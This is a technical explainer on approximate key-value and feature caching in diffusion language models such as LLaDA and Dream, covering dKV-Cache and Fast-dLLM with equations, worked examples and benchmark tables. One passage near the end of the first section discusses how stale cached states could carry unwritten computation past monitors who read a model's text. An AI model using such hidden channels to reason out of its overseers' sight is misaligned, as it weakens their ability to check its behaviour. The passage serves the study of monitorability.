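# Reusing cached keys, values and features across denoising steps in diffusion language models

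## Why does a diffusion language model recompute everything at each step?

Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from left to right, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. A diffusion language model instead starts from noise and turns it into text over many passes, and it can fill in positions in any order. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that add noise to numerical representations of tokens from models that corrupt the tokens themselves. A masked diffusion language model corrupts tokens by replacing them with a special mask symbol, and it generates text by replacing mask symbols with tokens over many steps.

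A plain diffusion language model is slow because it runs the whole network over the whole text at every step and keeps none of the internal results. Since 2025, researchers have sped these models up by storing some of those results and reusing them at later steps, even though they are no longer exactly right. The stored results go out of date because of how the network moves information between positions.

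### Generating text from masks

Most caching experiments use two openly released models. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presented LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) used less compute by starting from the weights of Qwen2.5, an existing autoregressive model, and training further on 580 billion tokens.

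For each training text, the training program draws a number t between 0 and 1, masks each token independently with probability t, and adjusts the network to predict the original tokens at the masked positions. Because t can fall anywhere in this range, the network is trained on texts with anything from a single masked token to every token masked.

To answer a prompt, the sampler (the program that runs the network and acts on its output) appends a preset number L of mask symbols to it. The network processes the prompt and masks together and outputs, for all masked positions at once, a probability for each token in its vocabulary (126,464 tokens in LLaDA). The sampler takes the most likely token at each position as its guess and uses that token's probability as its confidence. It keeps the most confident guesses, masks the other positions again, and runs the network on the result.

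A denoising step is one run of the network and the decision that follows it. The partial sequence consists of the tokens and mask symbols present at a given step, and anyone who logs the run can read it. A decoded token is one that has replaced a mask symbol, and in LLaDA's standard sampler it does not change after that. Given a question about the capital of France and seven masks to fill, a model might first decode "Paris" in sixth place, then the full stop, and then the words before "Paris".

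The number of steps can be chosen freely. With 512 masks and 256 steps, two tokens become final at each step. For their benchmark runs of the instruction-tuned LLaDA, Nie and colleagues set the number of steps equal to the answer length, so one token becomes final at each step. In the first step of a 256-token answer, the network predicts all 256 tokens and the sampler discards 255 of the predictions. Taking fewer steps saves time but lowers accuracy. In *dKV-Cache*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested Dream on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and its score fell from 76.9% with 256 steps to about 68% with 128 and 46.6% with 64. This loss is a good reason to try to reduce the computation within each step.

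Decoding order also affects accuracy. On GSM8K, the base version of LLaDA scored 52.3% when the sampler chose at random which guesses to keep and 64.7% when it kept the most confident ones. The instruction-tuned version scored only 12.9% with the confidence rule alone. It had been trained on answers padded with end-of-text tokens, and under this rule its output contained far too many of them. Nie and colleagues raised the score to 73.8% by dividing the answer into blocks, contiguous stretches of positions that the sampler completes in order from left to right. Several later caching methods built on the same division.

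Dream works in much the same way, except that the network's output at position i is its prediction for position i + 1, as in the autoregressive model Dream was adapted from.

### Inside one pass

Both models are transformers, a design from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. A transformer turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers in LLaDA) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, of which LLaDA has 32. Each layer consists of an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, and both add their output to the vectors instead of replacing them. With a normalisation step left out, the equations that Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give for a layer are:

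A = Hˡ + SelfAttention(Hˡ)

Hˡ⁺¹ = A + FeedForward(A)

Here H⁰ holds the vectors for the tokens themselves, and Hˡ holds the vectors after l layers. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts this sum into token probabilities.

The feed-forward sublayer handles each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, attention computes a query, a key and a value, using matrices that the network learned in training. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, and the better the match, the more of the other position's value it adds in:

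Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The matrices Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax turns each row of match scores into positive weights that sum to one. For a single position i, the formula gives a weighted sum of the values, oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. Real layers do this several times in parallel, in separate "heads" (LLaDA uses 32), which does not affect the argument.

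Within a layer, a position can influence other positions only through its key and value. A key-value cache stores these two vectors for every layer, so other positions can attend to this one without the model processing it again.

### Why an autoregressive model can cache without error

An autoregressive model uses causal attention, which restricts the sum to j ≤ i, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. When the model appends a token at position 20, the keys and values at position 5 don't change. The input to the first layer at position 5 depends only on token 5. The first layer's output there uses the keys and values at positions 1 to 5, so it depends only on tokens 1 to 5. The same is true of every later layer, because each one draws on those same five positions.

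To generate the next token, an autoregressive model needs one new query and the keys and values of all positions so far. Earlier steps have already computed all of these keys and values except the newest pair (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026). *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (Nguyen-Tri, Ranjan and Shen, 2025) gives the condition for reuse as an equation, in which the keys for positions 1 to t − 1 are the same at step t as at step t − 1. When this holds, reuse leaves the output unchanged.

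This kind of cache saves computation and is exact, meaning that its stored activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) equal what the network would get by recomputing them. Because the text determines everything in the cache, one could delete it mid-sentence, rebuild it and get the same continuation, apart from rounding differences.

### What one decoded token disturbs

LLaDA and Dream drop the causal restriction, so every position attends to every other, including later ones. This lets the model fill a gap in the middle of a text using the context on both sides. Suppose the sampler now decodes position k.

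When a new token replaces the mask symbol at position k, only the input vector at k changes, so the first layer's keys and values change only at k. But every position i has the term αᵢₖ vₖ in its attention sum. Both factors are now different, and since the weights must sum to one, the weights on all other positions shift as well. The residual stream after the first layer therefore changes at every position, including those of the prompt, whose tokens never change. Later layers compute their keys and values from this stream, so those change at every position too. In LLaDA, old keys and values remain exact in only one of the 32 layers, and only at positions the sampler did not change.

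The changes from one step to the next are usually small. Zhong and colleagues ran LLaDA on ten GSM8K problems and compared the final-layer vectors at consecutive steps. The average cosine similarity (1 means the vectors point the same way) stayed between roughly 0.96 and 0.99. Ten problems is a small sample, and a few positions could change a great deal without lowering the average much. Nguyen-Tri and colleagues also found little change at most steps, with more in the deeper layers.

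Drift is the difference between a cached activation and its recomputed version. Where drift is small, one can risk using an approximate cache, which reuses stored activations even though recomputation would give somewhat different results. *CoTA++* (2026), which deals with diffusion models for images and text together, treats approximation as unavoidable in practice, since under two-way attention nothing guarantees that any token's keys and values stay fixed. Models trained with attention restricted block by block can avoid this problem. A stale state is a cached activation computed from an earlier partial sequence, and refreshing it means recomputing it from the current one. Feature caches store the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers as well as keys and values.

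Ma and colleagues point to a further obstacle. An autoregressive model always decodes the position after the last token, so the network computes a single query. A diffusion sampler can choose which position to decode only after the network has run on all the candidates. Even if the keys and values of the decoded tokens never drifted, the network would still have to process every masked position.

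Nie and colleagues designed LLaDA on the assumption that it could not use key-value caching. Many autoregressive models share keys and values among attention heads to keep the cache small. LLaMA3 8B, for example, has 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values. LLaDA had no cache to shrink, so each of its 32 heads has its own keys and values, and the feed-forward sublayers were narrowed to keep the parameter count about the same. A cache added to LLaDA later therefore has to store four times as many keys and values per token as LLaMA3 8B's does.

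### The cost

Attention over L positions compares L queries with L keys, so the work in each layer grows as L² at every step. A diffusion model that decodes one token per step takes L steps, so the total is O(L³). An autoregressive model with a cache compares one new query with at most L keys at each of its L steps, so its total is O(L²). Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *dLLM-Cache* that this gap is why diffusion models respond slowly in practice, despite their promise of parallel decoding. For an answer of 256 tokens and no prompt, each head in each layer makes 16.8 million comparisons in the diffusion model and 32,896 in the autoregressive one, a ratio of about 510.

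The cubic formula gives the right growth for very long texts, but at ordinary lengths nearly all the computation comes from applying the learned matrices to each position. Going by LLaDA's published dimensions, the matrices in one layer take about 218 million multiplications per position, while comparing a query with 256 keys and summing 256 values takes about 2 million. For the whole answer, the diffusion model applies each layer's matrices to a position 256 × 256 = 65,536 times, and the autoregressive model does so 256 times. This ratio again grows in proportion to L, and a long prompt adds more work because the diffusion model reprocesses it at every step.

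On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned LLaDA without a cache used about 17 trillion arithmetic operations per generated token and produced 7 tokens per second on a consumer graphics card. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, an autoregressive model of that size with a cache needs about 15 billion per token, roughly a thousandth as many. An autoregressive system processes the whole prompt at once in a compute-heavy phase called prefill, which it runs once per request. *Sangam* (2026) describes plain diffusion decoding as effectively running a prefill at every step. Even with caching, diffusion steps still require far more computation than autoregressive ones.

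### What survives from one step to the next

Of everything the network computes in a step, the sampler keeps only the partial sequence. Zhong and colleagues stress that standard sampling carries token updates forward and discards the hidden states. The network does not receive the time t either. Nie and colleagues leave it out of the input because of a proof that the ideal prediction depends only on the tokens already visible. The sampler does keep a step counter and a schedule, but these are fixed before the run and contain nothing the network has computed.

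In plain sampling, the network therefore gives the same output for the same partial sequence, regardless of the order in which its tokens were decoded. Each step also passes on little of what it computed. When the sampler decodes one token, it picks one of at most 256 positions (8 bits) and one of 126,464 tokens (about 17 bits), so the step adds at most 25 bits to the partial sequence. The same step discards residual streams containing about 33 million numbers, counting one vector per position and layer. If the network gave a runner-up token a 40% probability, that probability is discarded too. The next pass may well compute a similar one, since its input is almost the same, but it does so from the visible tokens alone.

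With an approximate cache, two runs that reach the same partial sequence by different routes can continue differently, because a stale state depends on the partial sequence from some steps earlier. The cache can therefore carry unwritten state, meaning information in activations that does not appear as tokens in the partial sequence, from one step to the next.

Caching across denoising steps could matter to people who oversee models by reading what they write. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe that information in an autoregressive transformer moves only upward through the layers, and can return from a late layer to an early one only as a written token. If a problem takes more consecutive steps of computation than the layers allow, the model therefore has to write out some of its reasoning, and a monitor can check that text for signs of intended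 misbehaviour. They do not claim that the text is complete or that people will always understand it, and they warn that designs which reason in activations could remove the safeguard. Plain diffusion sampling is more restrictive than autoregressive generation because it doesn't carry even keys and values from one denoising step to the next. The longest chain of computation that can run without passing through anything a human can read is called the opaque serial depth. If a cache increases this depth, a complete log of partial sequences shows an overseer less than it seems to.

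These caches are meant to speed up generation, and most of what they store is close to what the network would have recomputed. In hidden-state feedback, by contrast, a late-layer activation from one step feeds into an early layer of the next. Zhong and colleagues built such a path on purpose and trained the model to use it. Whether a cache can also carry forward earlier computation that never appears in the text depends on how much information the stale states hold beyond the visible text, how long a chain of hidden computation they allow, and whether models use them. All three depend on which activations a method stores and how long it keeps them.

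## How does dKV-Cache reuse the keys and values of decoded tokens?

In standard sampling, a decoded token never changes again, so its keys and values are the obvious ones to store. Ma and colleagues built dKV-Cache (delayed key-value cache) on this idea. It works on existing models without further training. *Sangam* notes that it also caches token by token, so the sampler can still decode positions in any order. The cache is approximate, and its accuracy depends on how much a token's keys and values still change after the token is decoded.

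### Keys and values before and after decoding

Ma and colleagues ran LLaDA with 128 masks and 128 denoising steps and recorded each position's query, key and value vectors at every step. Keys from different steps were very similar, with plotted similarities from about 0.92 to 1. The query, key and value at a position changed much more between consecutive steps while the position was masked than after the sampler had decoded it. The largest change usually came when a token replaced the mask, which is the only time the input vector at that position changes. Other large changes came early in the run.

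Later work has mostly accepted this picture. *TraceQuery* (Jin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) credits dKV-Cache with the observation that each decoding decision strongly changes only a limited set of positions. But tokens differ in ways the averages don't show. *EntropyCache* (Cheong, Son and colleagues, 2026) shows one LLaDA token that settles almost at once and another that drifts for many steps. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that decoded positions keep drifting more in the deep layers when the sampler picks positions by confidence, as dKV-Cache's main variant does on LLaDA.

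### One step of dKV-Cache-Decode

The main variant, dKV-Cache-Decode, recomputes masked positions and reads decoded ones from the cache. Let I be the set of all positions, including the prompt, and Mₜ the set of positions that hold a mask symbol when step t begins. At step t the network processes only the positions in Mₜ₋₁, the ones that held a mask symbol when the previous step began. These are the positions that are still masked, plus whichever one the sampler has just decoded. In each attention head the calculation is:

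Kₜ = cached keys for I \ Mₜ₋₁, joined with new keys for Mₜ₋₁

Vₜ = cached values for I \ Mₜ₋₁, joined with new values for Mₜ₋₁

zₜ = softmax(Qₜ Kₜᵀ / √dₖ) Vₜ

Here I \ Mₜ₋₁ means every position outside Mₜ₋₁. Qₜ holds queries only for the positions in Mₜ₋₁, and zₜ is the attention output at those positions. The keys and values cover the whole sequence, so a masked position can still attend to every position. The method saves computation by skipping all matrix multiplications for the cached positions in every layer, including those in the feed-forward sublayers.

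After the step, dKV-Cache adds the keys and values of the just-decoded position to the cache. It leaves existing entries unchanged, so the cache can hold vectors computed at different steps.

When the sampler decodes one token per step, the number of masked positions falls from L to 1, so the network processes about half of the answer per step on average. Without a prompt, this roughly halves the work, which still grows as L³. A prompt increases the saving because all its positions are cached.

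Decoded tokens are scattered through the text, so gathering their cached keys and values from memory is slow. dKV-Cache therefore reorders the sequence to put the cached positions together at one end. Reordering does not change the result, because attention is a sum over positions and each token keeps the position encoding of its original place. The cache still adds considerable memory traffic, and Ma and colleagues found that generation was sometimes slower with it than without it when the GPU processed only one text at a time.

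### A five-position example

Suppose position 1 holds a prompt token and positions 2 to 5 hold masks. The sampler decodes position 4 at the end of step 1, position 2 at the end of step 2 and position 5 at the end of step 3. The table gives the step at which the network computed each key-value pair it uses.

| Step | Position 1 (prompt) | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Decoded at the end |
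|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 | position 4 |
| 2 | step 1, cached | step 2 | step 2 | step 2 | step 2 | position 2 |
| 3 | step 1, cached | step 3 | step 3 | step 2, cached | step 3 | position 5 |

At step 1 the cache is empty and the network processes all five positions. At step 2 it reads the prompt's key from the cache and processes the other four. Position 4 already has its token, but this is the first pass that takes that token as input instead of a mask symbol. The key computed for position 4 in this pass goes into the cache.

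At step 3 the network reads the key at position 4 from the cache. In every layer after the first, this key is stale because the network computed it while position 2 was masked, and position 2 has since received a token. A fourth step would process only positions 3 and 5. It would combine cached keys from steps 1, 2 and 3, each computed from a different partial sequence, whereas a full pass computes all keys from the same sequence.

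### Why caching waits one step

Caching position 4 as soon as the sampler decodes it would leave the chosen token out of the computation until the next refresh. The sampler picks a token only after the network has run, so the input at position 4 in step 1 was still a mask symbol. Step 2 would reuse the key and value computed from that input and process only positions 2, 3 and 5. In the deeper layers, the old keys and values might reflect the network's prediction for position 4, but not the token that the sampler chose.

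Ma and colleagues tested caching with and without the delay on GSM8K at different cache ratios. The cache ratio is the share of positions whose keys and values come from the cache, averaged over all steps. Without the delay, accuracy was acceptable at low ratios but fell quickly as the ratio rose towards one half, and ended near zero. With the delay, accuracy stayed close to the original at every ratio tested.

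The collapse fits the mechanism above. A higher cache ratio means fewer refreshes, and without the delay, fewer refreshes leave more of the written answer out of the computation. The experiment therefore mainly measures the harm from leaving tokens out, and gives much less evidence about the harm from ordinary drift, which is present in both versions.

A one-step delay may be too short for some models. In *FOCUS*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried the same delay on SDAR, a newer diffusion model that was initialised from autoregressive weights and generates one block at a time. Its GSM8K score fell from 89.20% to 84.92%. They then cached a token only after the sampler had also decoded its right-hand neighbour, and the score recovered to 88.02%. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, this change recovered only about a third of a seven-point loss. Liang and colleagues argue that models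 of this kind rely heavily on each token to predict the next one, so caching a token too early disturbs its neighbour.

Because Dream's predictions are shifted by one position, Ma and colleagues compared three caching rules for it on GSM8K:

- Storing each token's keys and values at its own position gave 76.34%.
- Storing those of the next position gave 32.68%.
- Waiting until a position's input was fixed and its prediction decoded gave 77.71%.

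The strictest rule did slightly better than the others, but it did not work with the reordering trick, so the main experiments use the first rule.

### Refreshing the cache

Drift can build up as more tokens appear, so dKV-Cache-Decode refreshes its cache every N steps by discarding all stored keys and values and running the network on every position, including the prompt. Ma and colleagues used N = 8 for the main LLaDA experiments and N = 4 for Dream, so the oldest cached vectors are seven steps old in LLaDA and three in Dream. On GSM8K, the accuracy loss stayed small even with a refresh only every 16 steps.

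A full refresh also erases whatever the cache carried over from earlier steps. In this variant, information that is in the cache but not in the written tokens therefore lasts at most one refresh interval, unless it influences which token the sampler writes before the refresh.

### Caching the prompt for the whole run

A prompt with several worked examples can be much longer than the answer. Full refreshes then account for most of the computation. If every fourth step is a full refresh, generation can become at most four times faster, however little computation the other three steps need.

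Ma and colleagues found that prompt tokens attend mostly to each other, so the answer has little effect on them. The Prefill variant therefore computes the prompt's keys and values only once. The PD variant (for prefill and decoding) does the same but periodically refreshes the keys and values of the decoded tokens.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Prefill variant made Dream 10.19 times faster but lowered its accuracy from 36.83% to 35.27%. The test used five examples in the prompt and 128-token answers. dKV-Cache-Decode refreshed the prompt's cached keys and values every four steps, which raised accuracy by only 0.44 points, to 35.71%, and reduced the speedup to 2.46 times.

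These prompt vectors are kept longer than any other states in any version of dKV-Cache. In a 256-step run, the last step uses keys and values that are 255 steps old. They contain no information from the steps in between, because the network computed them when the answer was still all masks. They can be recomputed exactly, apart from rounding, from the prompt and the answer length.

### The Greedy variant

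dKV-Cache-Decode still has to process every masked position, although the sampler may decode only one of them. The Greedy variant processes just a few positions at each step: the one about to be decoded, the one decoded at the previous step, and a small window of neighbours. The window contains at most six positions and worked better around the previously decoded position than around the current one. All other positions keep their old keys and values, including those that are still masked.

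The program can leave out most of the masked positions only if the next position to decode is known in advance. It therefore follows a predetermined order, such as a random one, instead of choosing by confidence. Without any cache, decoding in random order instead of by confidence lowered LLaDA's score on GSM8K from 77.56% to 72.25%.

Caching lowered the random-order score further, to 67.93% without a window and 68.23% with a window of four. The version with the window was 1.63 times faster than plain sampling. Uncached sampling with 62.5% of the steps ran at a similar speed and scored 65.58%.

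Each step between refreshes uses a fixed number of queries and at most L keys per query, so Ma and colleagues give the total computation as O(L²). This excludes the refreshes, which are full passes. In their main tests, the Greedy variant refreshed every second step, so half of all steps were full passes and the speed could at most double. At any fixed refresh interval, the computation for the full passes alone grows as L³. Refreshing less often increases speed. For a 128-token prompt and a 256-token answer, an interval of eight gave 49.1 tokens per second, compared with 21.7 for an interval of two and 12.4 without a cache. However, Ma and colleagues warn that intervals longer than two can reduce accuracy.

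The Greedy variant's stale states are only one step old in the main tests, yet its GSM8K score fell by about four points. dKV-Cache-Decode kept states for up to seven steps with no loss on the same benchmark. This suggests that which positions are stale matters more than how long they have been stale, which fits the finding that masked positions change most. However, the two variants also use different decoding orders, so staleness may not explain all of the difference.

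### Speed and accuracy

Ma and colleagues compared dKV-Cache-Decode on the instruction-tuned LLaDA with plain sampling and with the simpler speedup of halving the number of steps. All three methods used confidence to choose positions, and the cache refreshed every eight steps. The model had to write out its answers even on the multiple-choice tests, because the usual method of comparing the options' probabilities takes only one pass and would never have used the cache.

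| Benchmark | Plain sampling (%) | Half the steps (%) | dKV-Cache-Decode (%) | Speed with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.11 | 51.11 | 51.00 | 2.35× |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.56 | 77.91 | 78.85 | 1.92× |
| Math500 (harder mathematics) | 36.6 | 34.2 | 36.8 | 2.12× |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.80 | 27.68 | 28.13 | 2.42× |
| HumanEval (programming) | 39.63 | 33.54 | 46.34 | 1.83× |
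| MBPP (programming) | 40.4 | 33.8 | 40.4 | 1.86× |

The GSM8K gain is 17 of 1,319 problems and may well be due to chance. Halving the steps didn't lower the GSM8K score either, so this result gives little reason to prefer the cache. The evidence for caching is stronger on Math500 and MBPP, where halving the steps lowered the scores by 2.4 and 6.6 points respectively and caching did not lower them. The largest change is on HumanEval, where the cached version scored higher than plain sampling.

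The clearest loss is on GPQA, where the score falls by 2.67 points, or 12 of 448 questions. But all three scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether caching damages reasoning.

The comparison is clearer for Dream, because halving the steps lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 76.88% to 68.08%. With the same eight examples in the prompt and 256-token answers, dKV-Cache-Decode scored 76.57% and was 2.09 times faster than plain sampling. The Prefill variant scored 75.66% at 3.55 times the speed, and PD scored 74.07% at 3.32 times.

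Caching lowered scores more when the sampler also took fewer steps. With 128 steps for the same 256 tokens, plain sampling scored 68.81% and dKV-Cache-Decode 65.35%, a loss of 3.5 points compared with 0.3 at 256 steps. On HumanEval, with 256 steps for 512 tokens, caching lowered the score from 37.20% to 31.70%. One likely reason is that the cache is refreshed after a set number of steps, so twice as much text changes between refreshes when the sampler decodes two tokens per step.

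Caching was a better way to gain speed than cutting the number of steps from 128 to 64. With 128 steps, the PD variant of dKV-Cache scored 63.31% on GSM8K and was 6.6 times faster than the original 256-step run. Plain sampling with 64 steps scored 46.63% and was only four times faster.

The cache also takes up memory. For LLaDA with a 128-token prompt and a 256-token answer, dKV-Cache-Decode raised peak memory use from about 56 to 71 gigabytes, while increasing speed from 12.4 to 21.4 tokens per second.

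A cached model can score about the same as the uncached model and still write different text. In an example from Ma and colleagues, LLaDA solved a problem about how far a runner travels in eight hours. It worded its solution differently with no cache, with a cache refreshed every four steps and with a cache refreshed every 16 steps, but reached 72 kilometres each time. Jin and colleagues found more generally that cached runs decode positions in a different order from plain sampling, even when the predicted tokens agree. Small errors in the stored vectors can therefore affect which position the sampler fills next, and every later step starts from the resulting partial sequence.

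## How does Fast-dLLM freeze everything outside the current block?

dKV-Cache stores keys and values token by token, so its cached entries end up scattered through the text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM*, cache by block instead. The sampler fills the answer one block at a time. At most steps the network recomputes the current block and reads the keys and values of other positions from a cache. Like dKV-Cache, the method works on LLaDA and Dream without further training, and its cache is approximate.

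Fast-dLLM has two versions of the cache. The prefix cache stores keys and values for the prompt and the finished blocks. DualCache also stores them for the suffix, the masked positions after the current block. Fast-dLLM combines these caches with a rule for decoding several tokens per step, which accounts for a large part of the reported speed.

### One block from start to finish

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the answer has three blocks of 32 positions, which makes 196 positions in all. The sampler decodes four tokens per step, so each block takes eight steps. The second block covers positions 133 to 164.

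With DualCache, the first step of this block is a full pass over all 196 positions, and the cache stores the keys and values from every layer. Lou, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the warm step in *NPU Design for Diffusion Language Model Inference*. Filling the cache takes no extra step, because the same pass also gives predictions for the masked positions, from which the sampler decodes the block's first four tokens.

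In the next seven steps, the network processes only positions 133 to 164. Each of these positions still attends to all 196 positions, using new keys and values inside the block and stored ones outside it. The network recomputes the block's decoded positions along with its masked ones, so a newly decoded token enters the computation at the next step. Fast-dLLM therefore doesn't need the one-step delay that dKV-Cache uses.

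When the block is full, the sampler runs another full pass, which takes the finished block as input, replaces the whole cache and decodes the first tokens of the third block. This pass recomputes even the prompt and the first block, because under two-way attention their keys and values depend on the newly decoded tokens. A follow-up, *Fast-dLLM v2* (2025), uses models trained to generate block by block.

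With the prefix cache, the seven steps after the full pass reuse only the entries for positions 1 to 132. They process positions 133 to 196, so they recompute the suffix as well as the block. The new suffix vectors are approximate too, because the network computes them from stale keys and values in the prompt and the first block. Lou and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe this version as keeping the context fully fresh.

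In both versions, every stored vector that the network reads during a block comes from the full pass at the start of that block, whereas dKV-Cache-Decode can combine cached keys from several steps. A full pass takes only the tokens and mask symbols as input, so no stored vector is used after its block ends. In this example, the oldest vectors are seven steps old when the network last reads them. If the sampler decoded one token per step, they would be 31 steps old.

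### How much work each cache saves

The table counts the positions that the network processes in the example.

| | No cache | Prefix cache | DualCache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 8 × 196 = 1,568 | 196 + 7 × 96 = 868 | 196 + 7 × 32 = 420 |
| Block 2 | 8 × 196 = 1,568 | 196 + 7 × 64 = 644 | 196 + 7 × 32 = 420 |
| Block 3 | 8 × 196 = 1,568 | 196 + 7 × 32 = 420 | 196 + 7 × 32 = 420 |
| Total | 4,704 | 1,932 | 1,260 |

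The prefix cache reduces the count by a factor of 2.4 and DualCache by 3.7. The last block has no suffix, so there the two caches do the same work. For K blocks of B positions, S steps per block and N positions in total, the general counts are:

No cache: K·S·N

Prefix cache: K·N + (S − 1)·B·K(K + 1)/2

DualCache: K·N + (S − 1)·B·K

The term K·N counts the full passes and doesn't depend on how many steps a block takes. Caching therefore saves proportionally less when the sampler decodes more tokens at once. With one token per step, DualCache would reduce the count in the example by a factor of 5.3.

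Full passes make up 588 of DualCache's 1,260 positions, or 47%. Oved and Wolf (2026) measured a similar share of the time in *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, where they ran LLaDA with DualCache and blocks of 32. On GSM8K, the full passes took 1.04 of the 2.31 seconds per answer, or 45%.

Wu and colleagues report a much larger saving for a single step inside a block, from 7.68 to 0.48 trillion operations with a 256-token prompt and a 256-token answer. This sixteenfold reduction is the ratio of all 512 positions to the 32 in the block, and it leaves out the full passes. Peak memory use rises only slightly in their measurements, from 15.07 to 15.36 gigabytes.

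### The masked positions ahead of the block

All suffix positions hold the same mask symbol, so they start with the same input vector. In the deeper layers, their vectors differ only because of their positions and the information received from the rest of the text. The network uses these vectors to predict a token for each position, so the frozen keys and values reflect the model's predictions for those positions when the current block began.

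Suppose a problem asks for the total price of several items, and the first block will contain the working and the second the answer. At the first full pass there is no working yet, so the vectors stored for the second block can reflect only a prediction based on the prompt. Recomputing them after most of the working is written would take that working into account. DualCache instead keeps the old vectors until the first block is finished, and the network continues to attend to them while it chooses the remaining tokens. The earlier prediction can still influence those tokens, even though it doesn't appear in the text.

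Lou and colleagues point out that this gap grows as the block fills. In the worked example, the second step combines the stored suffix vectors with a block that contains four tokens. By the eighth step the block contains 28, but the suffix vectors still come from a pass in which the block contained none. Cheong and colleagues note that Fast-dLLM refreshes its cache only at block boundaries and does not detect when the cache has become stale.

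Wu and colleagues measured the drift by comparing LLaDA's keys and values from different steps. They averaged the cosine similarity over the prompt and over the last block, which represented the suffix. The similarities were close to 1 between steps within a single block, but between distant steps they fell to about 0.84 for the prompt and 0.88 for the last block. Similarity was high in every layer between steps 16 and 17, but lower in the deeper layers between steps 16 and 64.

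The last block may be too favourable a choice, because it is far from the text being written for most of the run, and masked positions seem to change most when decoding comes close to them. In *d2Cache*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2025) traced the keys of one masked position in LLaDA on a GSM8K problem. The keys changed slowly until about step 64, then quickly until the sampler decoded the position at about step 98, and then settled. In 64 other GSM8K examples, 90% of newly decoded tokens were within ten positions of the previously decoded token. Positions just past the end of the current block may therefore drift much more than the last block does.

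Even a large drift matters little if other positions hardly attend to the suffix. The direct error from stale values in the attention output at position i is

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (v̂ⱼ − vⱼ), summed over the suffix positions j,

where v̂ⱼ is the stored value and vⱼ the one that recomputation would give. Stale keys add a further error by shifting the weights αᵢⱼ. Jiang and colleagues combined the attention weights across all layers and found that masked positions received a negligible share compared with the prompt and decoded tokens. They show this for a single example, but it gives a plausible reason why freezing the suffix could be cheap.

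### Decoding several tokens at once

Fast-dLLM's other component works with or without a cache. At each step, the sampler decodes every masked position in the current block whose confidence reaches a threshold, which Wu and colleagues usually set at 0.9. If no position reaches it, the sampler decodes the one with the highest confidence, so every step decodes at least one position.

Choosing several tokens at once is risky because the network predicts each position separately. Asked for a two-word poker hand, a model might assign probability to both "high card" and "full house" and produce "high house". Wu and colleagues prove that high confidence limits this problem. If each of n chosen tokens has a probability above 1 − ε, and (n + 1)ε ≤ 1, those tokens are also the most likely combination. At a threshold of 0.9, the guarantee covers up to nine tokens at once. The proof assumes the model's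 separate predictions all come from one consistent joint distribution, which real models only approximate.

Oved and Wolf tested the threshold rule without any cache, so none of the speedup they measured comes from reusing old activations. On GSM8K, the rule reduced LLaDA's steps from 256 to an average of 78.5, while accuracy went from 77.94% to 78.17%. The instruction-tuned Dream needed 62.2 steps, and its accuracy went from 75.06% to 74.98%. Time per answer fell from 32.4 to 10.0 seconds for LLaDA and from 27.2 to 6.7 seconds for Dream.

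### Accuracy and speed of each part

Wu and colleagues tested the prefix cache and the threshold rule separately and together, on the instruction-tuned LLaDA and the base version of Dream. The table gives results for 256-token answers and blocks of 32. Accuracy is in per cent, and speed relative to plain sampling is in brackets. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

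| Model and benchmark | Plain | Prefix cache only | Threshold only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 79.3 | 79.5 (3.2×) | 79.2 (2.5×) | 78.5 (8.1×) |
| LLaDA, MATH | 33.5 | 33.3 (2.6×) | 33.4 (2.7×) | 33.2 (5.7×) |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 41.5 | 42.7 (1.3×) | 43.9 (3.3×) | 43.3 (3.7×) |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 29.4 | 29.6 (2.8×) | 28.4 (4.1×) | 28.2 (7.5×) |
| LLaDA, IFEval | 57.1 | 53.6 (1.3×) | 57.1 (2.0×) | 54.0 (2.3×) |
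| Dream, GSM8K | 75.0 | 74.3 (3.6×) | 74.2 (1.6×) | 74.8 (5.3×) |
| Dream, MATH | 38.4 | 36.8 (3.0×) | 37.9 (2.4×) | 37.6 (5.9×) |
| Dream, HumanEval | 49.4 | 53.7 (1.5×) | 49.4 (2.0×) | 54.3 (2.8×) |
| Dream, MBPP | 56.6 | 53.2 (3.1×) | 53.8 (2.8×) | 56.4 (6.8×) |

On GSM8K with LLaDA, the speedup from using the two parts together is about the product of their separate speedups. The prefix cache helps least on HumanEval and IFEval. For HumanEval, this is probably because the prompt contains no worked examples, so there is less to store.

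Wu and colleagues say that accuracy stays within one or two points of the original model, which is true of most of the table. The clearest exception is LLaDA on IFEval. Its score fell by 3.5 points with the cache and not at all with the threshold rule, so the cache is the likely cause, but with 512-token answers the cache lowered the IFEval score by only half a point. Dream's results on MBPP are hard to interpret because the cache and the threshold rule each lowered the score by about three points when used alone, but barely changed it when used together. Chance is probably involved, as it may be in Dream's gain of seven out of 164 problems on HumanEval.

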